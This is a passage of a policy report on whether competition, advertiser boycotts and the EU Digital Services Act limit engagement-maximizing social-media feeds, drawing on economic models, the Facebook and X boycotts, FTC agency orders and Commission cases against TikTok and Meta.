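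With 1.0 units of attention available, a single platform can get more of it by becoming more addictive, and it does so until the user gains nothing from joining. A rival prevents it from going that far. The table also suggests that a limit on use could help, because with two platforms, cutting the available attention from 1.0 to 0.6 raises the user's payoff from 0.072 to 0.112.

These results depend on people using several apps. If each user could join only one, two competing platforms would reduce addictiveness to zero. Most people use several, and TikTok took much of its audience's time from Meta's apps. The case in which competition makes feeds more addictive therefore seems closer to what happened.

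### When dissatisfied users leave

Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement*, studied how an app should choose content when dissatisfied users might not return. In their model, some content earns more now but leaves users less satisfied, which makes them less likely to come back. Users who have left are harder to win back, an effect they call friction. A more addictive rival increases friction because people who switch to it are less likely to return.

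Suppose an app earns 1 from each visit and discounts future revenue by 10% per period. As in Calvano and colleagues' example, a lukewarm user has a 60% chance of continuing to the next period and an enthusiast has a 99% chance. Without friction, a user who skips a period is just as likely to visit in the next one, while with complete friction they never return. The table gives the app's expected total revenue from each user, starting with the first visit.

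| | No friction | Complete friction |
|---|---|---|
| Lukewarm user (60%) | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| Enthusiast (99%) | 9.9 | 9.2 |
| Gain from turning one into the other | 3.5 | 7.0 |

Friction lowers the app's revenue but doubles what it gains by making a lukewarm user enthusiastic, so the app may give up some immediate revenue to please its users. For an unpopular app, friction instead reduces the gain from pleasing users. Raising the chance of a visit from 20% to 40% is worth 1.8 without friction but only 0.3 with it. An addictive rival could therefore push a strong platform to improve while leaving a weak one with little incentive to do so.

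This is the most hopeful model, but it assumes people come back because they are satisfied. If they come back out of habit, a platform under the same pressure could respond by making its feed more addictive.

Creators can also make a feed less satisfying. In Immorlica and colleagues' model, each creator chooses how much effort to put into quality, which users like, and into tricks such as clickbait, which they dislike. Both raise engagement, but tricks do so with less effort. Users watch only content they find at least as good as doing something else.

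In the simplest case, tricks are free and all users tolerate them equally. A creator whose video still benefits users can add more tricks and outrank the others without losing viewers. Creators therefore keep adding tricks until users gain nothing by watching. If the platform recommended videos at random, tricks would win no extra views, and users would be better off as long as even effortless videos had some value.

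Ranking by engagement can also produce less engagement than ranking by quality. It picks the most engaging of the videos that exist, but it also influences which videos creators make. Platforms can't observe quality directly, however, so no real system could rank by it perfectly. Immorlica and colleagues' suggestion that engagement ranking may fail to keep users is also an inference, since their model has only one platform and users have no better feed to move to.

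### Whether users see the harm

In Ichihashi and Kim's model, users know how addictive each app is before joining. *Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, an incumbent and a new entrant each decide how much harmful but engaging content to show. "Rational" users take the harm into account when choosing a platform, while "naive" users ignore it. If both platforms showed the same amount, all users would prefer the incumbent.

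The incumbent can show as much harmful content as possible and keep only the naive users, or show less and keep everyone. Suppose each remaining user spends 60 minutes a day on the most harmful feed. Without a rival, the incumbent could keep the rational users with a milder feed on which people spend 50 minutes. If a rival might offer a harmless feed, the incumbent would need an even milder feed to keep them, and people would spend 40 minutes on it.

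| Share of users who are rational | Minutes per potential user, most harmful feed | Milder feed, no rival | Milder feed, with a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54 | 50 | 40 |
| 25% | 45 | 50 | 40 |
| 50% | 30 | 50 | 40 |

When 10% of users are rational, the most harmful feed is most profitable with or without a rival. When half are rational, the milder feed is most profitable, and competition makes it milder still. At 25%, a monopolist would choose the milder feed, but an incumbent with a rival would rather give up the rational users. At such intermediate shares, the full model has no fixed outcome because each platform varies its feed to stay unpredictable. If the incumbent's advantage is large enough, users still do worse on average than under a monopoly.

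In this model, losing users does little to punish the incumbent. If few users are rational, the incumbent chooses to let them go and earns more from those who stay. The rational users have no better option than the entrant, so the entrant shows them harmful content until its app is barely worth joining. Helping the entrant improve its technology would then only let it show more harmful content. Making users more aware of the harm leads both platforms to show less of this content, but it can also leave a strong incumbent with the whole market.

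TikTok's rise doesn't fit this pattern well, since the newcomer optimized hardest for engagement. In the model, the entrant can take the naive users while the incumbent keeps the rational ones, unless the incumbent has a strong advantage. But Meta copied TikTok instead of settling for the more cautious users.

Research on self-control suggests that most people are somewhere between the two types. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report in *Digital addiction* that addiction drives about a third of social media use. In the experiment in their working paper of the same title, people used social media substantially less when they could limit their own future screen time, so many of them knew they had a problem. But they underestimated it and gave little thought to how current use forms later habits. Banchio and colleagues find that their main results hold when users vary in how much of the harm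 they take into account.

### When everyone else stays

A large platform can also keep users because it has learned from so many of them. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab, 2022) models two platforms that each choose a learning algorithm to attract as many users as possible. Recommendations improve with a better algorithm or more data.

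Suppose the best available algorithm is worth 60 to a user when it learns from that user alone and 90 when it learns from everyone. A platform that already has all the users can keep them with an algorithm worth only 61, because a user who leaves without the others gets at most 60 elsewhere. If they all moved together to a rival with the best algorithm, they would each get 90.

Sharing data between the platforms doesn't fully solve the problem. To learn what people like, an algorithm sometimes has to recommend items whose appeal is uncertain, which makes the feed worse for the users who receive them. Users prefer a platform that leaves this experimenting to its rival, so both platforms experiment too little. The model assumes that platforms maximize user numbers rather than engagement, so it explains how a company can keep its users despite a poor feed, but not why it would choose an addictive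 one. TikTok overcame Meta's advantage in data, perhaps because short videos let its software learn quickly.

Friends can hold people in place too. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked how much money each student would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The researchers would later draw a payment at random and offer it only to students whose answers implied they would accept, which gave students a reason to answer honestly. They then asked what the students would want if other participants at their university were also being asked to quit, and finally if every participant there had to quit. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), by the same researchers, gives the average answers of people who used each app:

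| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Quitting alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| Quitting when others are asked to quit too | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| Everyone quitting together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

Students who didn't use the apps wanted them gone even more than users did. When these students are included, the amount students would pay to have everyone quit rises to $43 for TikTok and $9 for Instagram. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people feel pressure to use a product because others do, although they would prefer that it didn't exist. Among users who wished the apps didn't exist, 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. The lower figure for TikTok makes sense, since its feed depends much less on friends.

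The existence of the trap is better established than its size. The prices users stated imply that 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would be better off if everyone quit. When asked directly, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer a world without the app, which reverses the order of the two apps. Four weeks without an app on one campus is also very different from abolishing it, and older users may care less about missing out.

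A trap of this kind protects any large network, even one with a feed that does little to maximize engagement, so it doesn't by itself reward engagement optimization. But it weakens the main way users could punish that optimization, and it gives companies a reason to make staying off their platforms more unpleasant. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that TikTok hides comments, and X hides full threads, from people without accounts, and that platforms may design notifications to increase the fear of missing out.

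Competition for status can have a similar effect. UNSW BusinessThink's *Why social media platforms thrive (despite making users worse off)* describes a model by Robert Akerlof, Richard Holden and DJ Thornton in which a few people who enjoy the attention join early, and others follow because being left out is worse than taking part. Public counts of likes and followers make people care more about how they compare with others, which makes the network larger but its users less happy. A tax equal to the harm each user does to others may not break up such a network, because one person's departure leaves it almost the same size.

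A platform that stops maximizing engagement on its own can lose users to its rivals. *Why Efficient Reforms Fail* (2026) argues that a fine makes a feature such as infinite scroll more expensive but still leaves it available, so a ban may work where a fine fails. A large enough fine could presumably have the same effect as a ban.

Platforms might even benefit from a common limit. In a version of Ichihashi and Kim's model where addictive features are costly to develop, rivals can spend so much taking attention from each other that all would earn more under a shared cap, though none would gain by adopting it alone.

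## Advertiser boycotts of YouTube, Facebook and X

Advertisers supply most of a platform's revenue and can stop paying overnight, so they should be able to punish it more easily than users can. Many large brands stopped advertising on YouTube in 2017, on Facebook in July 2020 and on X from late 2022. Only X seems to have suffered lasting financial damage. In all three cases the advertisers objected mainly to the content on the platform, and much less to how it was ranked.

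### YouTube in 2017

In 2017 the journalist Alexi Mostrous revealed that automated systems were placing well-known brands' advertisements on YouTube videos linked to terrorist groups, and beside inappropriate sexual content. Procter & Gamble, PepsiCo and others withdrew their advertising and demanded guarantees that this would stop. Procter & Gamble did not return for a year, according to *Stop hate for profit* (Hill, 2025), a comparison of attempts to influence platforms through their advertisers.

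YouTube responded mainly by changing which videos could earn money. It blocked more videos by keyword and raised the requirements for channels to share in advertising revenue. Many creators lost income in what became known as the "adpocalypse". But videos without advertisements could still appear in recommendations and add to watch time. YouTube began demoting borderline videos only in 2019, partly because advertisers distrusted the platform, so the boycott may have had a delayed effect on ranking.

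The cost to YouTube is hard to estimate because Alphabet did not report YouTube's revenue separately at the time. Alphabet's share price is a poor guide too, since most of its income came from search. Any loss had evidently ended by 2019, when YouTube's advertising revenue grew by about 35%.

### Facebook in July 2020

The Facebook boycott began during the protests that followed the police murder of George Floyd. Facebook had been more lenient than other platforms towards inflammatory statements by President Donald Trump. A coalition of civil rights groups, including the Anti-Defamation League and the NAACP, asked companies not to advertise on Facebook in July, in a campaign called Stop Hate for Profit.

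More than 1,000 companies joined the Facebook boycott, including Verizon, Unilever and Levi Strauss. Fortune (2020) reported in July that the participants included 90 of Facebook's 500 largest advertisers. Many planned to resume advertising in August, although Unilever had said it would stay away for the rest of the year.

The coalition wanted Facebook to remove groups devoted to white supremacy, militias and violent conspiracies, and to refund advertisers whose ads had appeared beside content it later took down. One demand concerned the recommender. In the NAACP's published wording, Facebook was to stop "recommending or otherwise amplifying" groups associated with hate, misinformation or conspiracies. This would have excluded certain groups but left Facebook free to maximize engagement with everything else.

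Facebook's shares fell 8.3% on the day Unilever joined the boycott, reducing the company's market value by $56 billion, according to TechCentral's *Mark Zuckerberg $7-billion poorer amid Facebook ad boycott* (2020). But Axios' *Facebook hate-speech boycott had little effect on revenue* (2020) reported that advertising revenue in the first three weeks of July was 10% higher than a year earlier. Growth in the previous quarter had been 11%, already the slowest since the company went public in 2012, because the pandemic had reduced advertising everywhere. In November, Fortune (2020) found little sign of the boycott in the third-quarter results.

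The boycotters mostly kept their word. *More Than 1000 Companies Boycotted Facebook* (Hsu and Lutz, 2020) cites outside estimates that Facebook's 100 largest advertisers spent $221.4 million in the first 29 days of July, 12% less than the top 100 had spent a year earlier. The nine that had formally joined the boycott cut their spending from $26.2 million to $507,500.

Facebook could withstand the boycott because its 100 largest advertisers supplied about 16% of its revenue, and it had more than 9 million others. If all 100 had left for a month and nobody else had bought their ad space, Facebook would have lost about 1.3% of a year's revenue, or roughly $1.1 billion in 2020. Zuckerberg reportedly told employees that the advertisers would be back "soon enough" and that Facebook would not change its policies "because of a threat to a small percent of our revenue."

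Facebook nevertheless changed several policies over the next few months. In August it suspended thousands of groups, pages and accounts that it linked to hateful content and conspiracy theories. It later tightened its rules for groups and banned Holocaust denial, and it agreed to create a senior civil rights post. Hill credits the boycott with adding to criticism that was already pushing Facebook in this direction. The company was also under pressure over the coming election, so it is unclear how much of this it would have done anyway. In September it decided to stop counting angry reactions, after a debate that had begun well before the boycott.

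### X from late 2022

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, promised to loosen its content rules and cut many of the staff who enforced them. Advertisers feared that their brands would appear beside hate speech. According to X's legal complaint, at least 18 members of an advertising industry alliance stopped buying ads in November and December, and dozens more reduced their spending substantially. Musk publicly swore at the companies that had left and said he didn't want them back.

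The only figures for the damage come from X, which was seeking compensation. *Plaintiff X Corporation’s Response to Defendants’ Joint Motion to Dismiss* (2025) says that advertisers withheld billions of dollars and that auction prices "plummeted". It also accuses the World Federation of Advertisers, a trade association, of boasting that it had cut Twitter's revenue by 80%. X has no share price to check these claims against, because Musk took the company private.

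The loss seems to have been serious, and X seems to have tried to reverse it. Its lawyers described long efforts to win advertisers back. When X dropped Unilever from its lawsuit in October 2024, Unilever said that X had "committed to meeting our responsibility standards", according to The Star's *Musk’s X reaches deal to drop Twitch from lawsuit over ad spending* (2025). Unilever alone seems to have obtained a promise from X that 1,000 companies could not have forced Facebook to make by withholding money.

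### Why X lost more than Facebook

Both platforms sell much of their advertising space through auctions, so the revenue they lose in a boycott depends on which advertisers are still bidding. The table assumes a simplified auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. It compares two imaginary platforms that sell the same space, priced per thousand views.

| | Platform with strong small bidders | Platform with weak small bidders |
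|---|---|---|
| Bids from two large brands | $10.00 and $9.00 | $10.00 and $9.00 |
| Bids from two small businesses | $8.50 and $8.00 | $3.00 and $2.00 |
| Price before the boycott | $9.00 | $9.00 |
| Price after both brands leave | $8.00 | $2.00 |
| Loss | 11% | 78% |

Facebook's small advertisers were often online shops that could trace sales to particular ads and, as Axios noted, had few other places to advertise. When large brands left, these businesses could buy the ad space for slightly less. Twitter relied much more on large companies that wanted to keep their names in front of the public. Those companies had many alternatives and could lose more from a damaged reputation than they gained from the ads.

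Devaux (2025), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, studied one American skincare brand that kept advertising on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 boycott. Compared with the brand's ads on Microsoft's network, the price of showing its Facebook and Instagram ads fell by 49% and the share of viewers who clicked fell by 19%. Both recovered after Facebook's August bans. Devaux concludes that the bans helped, although many boycotters were returning at about the same time.

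This brand's experience can't have been typical, because Facebook's revenue would probably not have grown by 10% if prices had halved for every advertiser. The software had also started showing more of the brand's ads to men, who were not its usual customers, and that could have lowered both the price and the click rate. Devaux also reports that each click became more expensive, which is puzzling because clicks should have become cheaper if prices fell by more than the click rate did. The study is better evidence that a boycott can disturb an ad auction than of how much Facebook lost.

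The length of the boycotts also mattered. Most companies that boycotted Facebook left for a fixed month, so Facebook only had to wait. Advertisers left X because of its new owner's policies and set no date for returning.

### What advertisers were objecting to

After a gunman livestreamed shootings at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, the World Federation of Advertisers set up the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM). It brought large advertisers and their agencies together with platforms including YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. In 2020 GARM published a "brand safety floor", a list of the kinds of content that should carry no advertising, and a scale of risk for content that some advertisers might accept. The categories included terrorism, hate speech, explicit sex and illegal drugs.

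A platform could meet these standards by removing the worst posts, or just keeping ads away from them, and still rank everything else by how long it held people's attention. Few brands would be embarrassed to appear beside a harmless video, even if a teenager is watching it at two in the morning. Advertisers also benefit from long sessions, so they have much less reason to complain about compulsive use than about offensive content.

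Facebook took advantage of this difference in 2020. According to Hill, it answered the civil rights groups partly by pointing to its membership of GARM, which let it claim to meet advertisers' standards without accepting the coalition's demands. Advertisers' standards can also suppress material that harms nobody. Researchers whom Hill cites argue that brand safety rules have hurt journalists and sexual minorities, because platforms find it easier to remove whole categories than to judge each post. Tumblr lost much of its audience when it banned adult content to please advertisers.

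Boycotts can still limit optimization for engagement indirectly, because some of the content that advertisers avoid is also very engaging. But this effect is weakest at a company like Facebook, which has millions of small advertisers, and it does little to reduce the kinds of overuse that Kleinberg and colleagues' model describes.

### X's lawsuit and the end of GARM

In July 2024 the Republican-led US House Judiciary Committee accused GARM of organizing boycotts of platforms and news outlets it disliked. X sued the World Federation of Advertisers and several of its members in a Texas federal court on August 6. The federation closed GARM three days later.

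American antitrust law lets a company refuse to buy from any seller, but an agreement among competitors to refuse together can be illegal. X argued that GARM's members had agreed to stop buying from platforms that fell below GARM's standards, each knowing that the others would do the same. Its best evidence was an email in which the Danish energy company Ørsted told GARM that it had "stopped all paid advertisement" on Twitter "based on your recommendations". X said that stopping went against Ørsted's own interests, and that other members had cut their spending in parallel.

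The advertisers replied that GARM's standards were voluntary and that each company had made its own decision. They also said that X had not identified who agreed to do what, or when and where, according to MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit*. Even without an agreement, they had an obvious reason to leave, which was to avoid extremist posts. Techdirt's *Turns Out That Advertisers Not Wanting To Fund Neo-Nazi-Adjacent Content* called this a basic business decision. That plausibly explains why many companies left at once, but it doesn't fully explain the Ørsted email, which suggests that at least one member was acting on GARM's advice.

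Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the case in March 2026 without deciding whether the advertisers had colluded. Even if they had, Boyle ruled, X had not described the kind of harm that antitrust law covers. The advertisers were not trying to help a rival platform monopolize the market or to stop anyone else from advertising on X. Boyle wrote that the only harm X asserted was that "its customers collectively chose X's competitors over X," as quoted by Simpson Thacher (2026), the law firm representing Tyson Foods.

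Some antitrust specialists think this reasoning is wrong. Yun (2026) argues in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant* that when members of a trade association bargain jointly with a supplier, the supplier is the direct victim, whether or not any of its rivals take part. The American Antitrust Institute also criticized how Boyle treated the question of injury, but took no position on whether the alleged boycott harmed competition. X could therefore win its appeal on this point and still fail to prove that an illegal agreement existed.

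X and the World Federation of Advertisers settled in July 2026. The federation promised not to restart GARM or create anything similar, according to its *WFA and X settle over GARM litigation* (2026). X continued its appeal against ten advertisers, and the US Justice Department backed X in August, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026). Law360 reported in *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit* that Mars, CVS, Nestlé and other brands have asked the appeals court to uphold the dismissal.

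### The Federal Trade Commission and the agencies

Large brands usually buy advertising through agencies, and the FTC has been restricting how these agencies choose where to place it. The first restriction came in September 2025, when the FTC approved Omnicom's $13.5 billion purchase of a competitor, the Interpublic Group. As a condition of the approval, Omnicom may not withhold advertising from publishers because of their political or ideological views unless an individual client expressly tells it to.

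The final order is broader than the FTC's first draft. MediaPost's *FTC Gives Final Omnicom/IPG Approval, Imposes Ideological Restrictions* notes that it also covers "viewpoints as to the veracity of news reporting". An agency may therefore be taking a legal risk if it decides on its own to avoid a site because it considers the site's news unreliable.

In April 2026 the FTC and eight states accused three more agencies, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, of colluding illegally since 2018. According to the complaint, the agencies used GARM and another industry body to agree on a common brand safety floor that covered "misinformation". The FTC argued that the common floor ended competition among agencies to offer clients different or better protection, and threatened to cut off every site below it from advertising. The agencies accepted orders against such agreements, and a court approved the orders.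 In June the FTC brought a similar case against Havas, which also settled. All six of the largest agency groups are now under such orders, counting Interpublic as part of Omnicom.

The settlements don't establish that the agencies broke the law. MediaPost's *FTC* reported that WPP said it had neither admitted nor denied the charge, and no court has tested the evidence at trial. In *The FTC’s Consent Order in the Omnicom Ad Agency Merger*, Public Knowledge objects that tens of thousands of advertisers, each with its own criteria, decide where ads go. It also doubts that part of the Omnicom order is constitutional.

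If that account of how advertisers decide is right, the orders may not bring much money back to X, because each company can still tell its agency not to advertise there. But the orders make it riskier for agencies to set common standards or plan a joint withdrawal. Facebook withstood a coordinated boycott by more than 1,000 companies, so advertisers who must each decide alone are even less of a threat to it.

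## The European Union's Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand changes to how a large platform's feed works and fine a company that refuses. During 2026 the Commission accused TikTok and Meta of designing feeds that harm their users. By early December it had not made a final decision in any of these cases, so no company had yet paid a fine under the Act for the design of its recommender.

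### What the Act requires

Five articles of the Act matter most for recommender systems. The Act defines "very large" platforms as those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population.

| Article | Who must comply | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Online platforms, except small companies | Explain the main factors that decide what a feed recommends, why some count for more, and how users can change them |
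| 28 | Platforms open to minors, except small companies | Give minors a high level of privacy, safety and security |
| 34 | Very large platforms | Assess "systemic risks" every year, and before launching features likely to affect them seriously |
| 35 | Very large platforms | Reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures |
| 38 | Very large platforms | Offer at least one version of each feed that does not depend on profiling the user |

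A company can satisfy Article 27 by explaining in general terms that its feed favours videos people are likely to finish. It doesn't have to publish the exact weights or change them. Articles 34 and 35 go further. The systemic risks they cover include harm to people's physical and mental well-being, and the remedies can include changes to the recommender. But as Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) points out, neither article mentions infinite scroll, autoplay or engagement optimization.

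Article 38 helps only people who choose the alternative feed. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, complained that Facebook and Instagram made that feed hard to find and kept returning users to the one based on profiling. In October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make the choice easy to reach and to keep it when a user closes the app or moves to another section. Meta had two weeks to comply, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million. It said it would appeal.

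The order probably wouldn't reduce Meta's engagement much while the profiled feed remains the default. Estimates of the share of Twitter and X users who chose a chronological feed range from 1% to 24%. If the same share of Meta's users chose one and cut their use by 20%, as in the 2020 Facebook experiment, total time would fall by 0.2% to about 5%. This assumes that people who choose the feed would cut their use as much as people whom researchers assigned to it.

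### From a request for information to a fine

The Commission usually starts by asking a company for information. If it suspects a breach, it opens formal proceedings and may later issue preliminary findings, which explain what it thinks the company did wrong. The company can then examine the Commission's files and reply in writing, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators. The company can also offer commitments, and the Commission can close the case by making them binding. Otherwise the Commission may issue a non-compliance decision, with a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The company can challenge that decision in the EU's courts.

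Stanciuc (2026), in *EU*, put Meta's maximum fine at about $12 billion, based on 2025 turnover of about $201 billion. If the Commission counted all of ByteDance's turnover in TikTok's case, the maximum would be about $11 billion, which is 6% of Forbes's turnover estimate for 2025.

The quickest case concerned a scheme that rewarded users for engagement, which TikTok introduced in France and Spain in April 2024 through TikTok Lite, a smaller version of its app. Users earned points for watching and liking videos, following creators and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. The Commission suspected that the scheme was addictive and that TikTok had launched it without the risk assessment Article 34 requires. It opened proceedings on April 22 and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself two days later, and in August it made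 a binding commitment to withdraw the scheme from the EU and not to launch a substitute.

The case took 105 days, but TikTok gave up only an experiment that had run for a few weeks in two countries. It kept the For You feed, which held users' attention without payments.

In December 2025 the Commission issued the first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, for selling "verified" badges that could mislead users about whose identity X had checked, keeping a deficient archive of advertisements, and making it hard for researchers to get public data. None of these violations involved ranking. In January 2026 the Commission extended its investigation of X to the recommender, including X's plan to base it on Grok, an AI model from another of Musk's companies.

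The timing of X's fine gives some idea of how long the other cases might take. Verfassungsblog calculates that the decision against X came about 17 months after the preliminary findings. The last column of this table applies the same interval to the open cases against TikTok and Meta over the design of feeds and accounts.

| Case | Proceedings opened | Preliminary findings | Decision at the same pace |
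|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, addictive design | February 2024 | February 2026 | July 2027 |
| Facebook and Instagram, addictive design | May 2024 | July 2026 | December 2027 |
| TikTok, minors' accounts | February 2024 | July 2026 | December 2027 |
| TikTok, "rabbit holes" | February 2024 | November 2026 | April 2028 |

Appeals could add years. The design cases could also take longer than the case over X's badges because they raise newer legal questions, although a settlement would be faster.

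### Addictive design at TikTok and Meta

Regulators use the term "addictive design" for features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and frequent notifications that they say encourage compulsive use. The Commission first challenged such features under the Act in February 2026, in findings that also covered TikTok's highly personalized recommender.

The European Commission wrote in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) that a constant supply of new videos puts users' brains into "autopilot mode" and may reduce self-control. It accused TikTok of ignoring signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. The Commission found TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss and said that its parental controls require time and skill from parents.

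A Commission spokesperson made a weaker argument to reporters. According to the transcript of the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 06/02/2026* (2026), the spokesperson said that TikTok had 170 million users in the EU, most of them children. Most of them can't be children, because the EU has only about 80 million people under 18. The spokesperson also said that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spent four to five hours a day on TikTok. That figure is more useful, though heavy use alone doesn't show that TikTok's design caused it.

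The Commission wanted TikTok to phase out features such as infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender. In a statement to Stokel-Walker, TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and said it would challenge them by every means available (*The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026).

In July the Commission made similar accusations against Meta in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). It faulted the company for disregarding how much minors use the apps at night and how optimizing formats such as Reels could lead to compulsive use. It found that users could easily dismiss Meta's time-management tools, including those on by default for teenagers, and doubted that wellness tips on a separate "safety centre" page did enough to reduce the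 risk.

The Commission wanted Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks, and make the recommender "less engagement-oriented". Meta can contest the findings before any decision. The Commission is separately investigating possible rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram and Meta's checks on children under 13. It issued preliminary findings on the age checks in April.

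How much this would hurt Meta depends on what "less engagement-oriented" means. Facebook's tests of survey-based ranking reduced misinformation and inflammatory content, and Meta might argue that adding more such signals is enough. If the Commission insisted on something closer to a chronological feed, Meta could lose much more of its users' time. Turning off infinite scroll could also reduce engagement, even if the ranking score stayed the same, because users would have to decide more often whether to continue.

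Two weeks later, the Commission issued findings about minors' TikTok accounts. TikTok lets minors make their accounts public, and can then recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any user through the For You feed. The Commission said in *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026) that a minor's videos should by default be visible only to users the minor has accepted. It also wanted TikTok to stop recommending minors' videos through For You, which would reduce the number of videos the software can choose from without changing how it ranks the rest.

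TikTok responded that its teen accounts already had more than 50 privacy and safety features and that it would review the findings (Tar, 2026, *TikTok faces EU preliminary findings over minors' account settings*).

### TikTok's rabbit holes

The findings of November 6, 2026 concern the recommender most directly. The Commission accused TikTok of failing to assess and reduce the risk that For You would keep showing people videos about sadness, self-harm or body image once they had shown an interest. Officials said that EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender, and one said the investigation was "addressing a business model" (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*).

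Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that were legal and allowed under TikTok's rules. A single video about what someone eats in a day may be harmless, but officials said hundreds or thousands of similar ones could damage a viewer's mental health. The videos last roughly ten seconds each, so a person could watch a thousand in under three hours.

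The Commission uses "rabbit hole" mainly to mean repetition, whereas the researchers who studied YouTube looked for recommendations that became steadily more extreme. Repetition is easier to demonstrate, because software that predicts interest tends to offer more of whatever held someone's attention before. It is harder to tell whether the videos made people unhappy or whether people who were already unhappy sought them out. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, so outsiders can't check how well it separated these explanations.

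Other evidence supports the charge of repetition. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) cites Amnesty International research in which a child's account went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones in less than an hour. Some of those videos included suicidal thoughts. Amnesty campaigns against TikTok's feed, and a few test accounts can't show how often this happens to real users.

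TikTok says it already breaks up such sequences with "dispersion" software, which avoids showing too many similar videos in a row. The Commission found this ineffective. It also found that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. TikTok told the news service MLex that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and distorted how the platform works. It added that it gives users direct control over what they see.

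The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want and rely less on signals such as viewing time. This would remove much of the advantage TikTok gets from learning from swipes, and might make its recommendations much less accurate. People who feel low may also sincerely ask for videos about sadness, so following their stated wishes could still show them one such video after another. A strict limit on repetition would address this problem more directly.

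TikTok might also argue that a "like" is an explicit signal. A feed that ranked videos by predicted likes would still maximize engagement, so the effect of this change depends on which signals the Commission would accept.

### Paperwork or design

Critics of the Act complain that its enforcement is slow and depends on companies' own reports. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains why TikTok's 2025 risk report gives them good reason. In the report, TikTok acknowledged that repeatedly watching certain permitted videos could harm people's well-being. But it grouped this risk with others, such as extended use and social comparison, and rated them together as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them.

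TikTok supported the lower rating partly with figures on videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion deals with videos that don't break the rules, so the removal figures don't measure whether it works. TikTok also reported how many people used its safety tools but didn't measure whether the tools helped. A useful test would compare how often users with and without a safeguard get another video on the same troubling theme.

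TikTok seems to have had the means to measure whether its safeguard reduced repetition. Martin cites a Bloomberg report that the company kept about 10% of users in a control group that did not get changes meant to prevent repeated exposure. The group included a 16-year-old American who died by suicide in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide.

TikTok cannot comply just by writing better reports, because Article 35 requires safeguards to be effective. The Commission tested what the For You feed showed and whether users could change it. Its requests have also become more specific. In February it called on TikTok to adapt its recommender, and in November it demanded that the recommender rely less on viewing time. The criticism that enforcement is about paperwork therefore fits the early stages better than the recent cases.

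The demands may still fail in court. Verfassungsblog argues that a public authority should punish companies only under rules that make clear in advance what they must do. Articles 34 and 35 don't define addictive design, and the Commission hasn't used its power under Article 35 to issue guidelines on that risk. Telling Meta to disable autoplay by default is also much more specific than telling it to reduce risks to mental well-being.

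This argument is weaker when the users are minors. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on Article 28 that run to more than 60 pages (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*). It advised platforms to adapt their recommenders and to give children's explicit signals priority over behavioural ones. However, the Commission had opened the design investigations more than a year earlier. The guidelines also don't settle what companies owe to adults, whom the addictive-design findings cover too.

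A Verfassungsblog post suggests that the preliminary findings may be an opening offer in a negotiation. The Commission can ask for specific changes, and a company may accept some of them to avoid years of litigation. The TikTok Lite case ended with a commitment, although abandoning a trial of gift vouchers is much easier than giving up viewing time. If Meta or TikTok agreed to redesign its feed, users would benefit sooner than if the case went to court, but it would remain unclear whether the Act required the change.

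The criticism about speed is harder to answer. The Commission took almost three years to produce its findings on rabbit holes, and TikTok doesn't have to change its ranking while the case continues. In September, a Commission official said that a clear list of dos and don'ts for children's safety could make enforcement faster (Brandstätter, 2026, *Online platforms could face child-safety dos and don’ts list, EU official says*). An EU expert panel proposed going further by making platforms prove that they are safe for children (Tech Policy Press, *Europe wants platforms to prove they are safe for children*).

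Officials told Martin that the TikTok investigation directly inspired a provision in the proposed KIDS Act that would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

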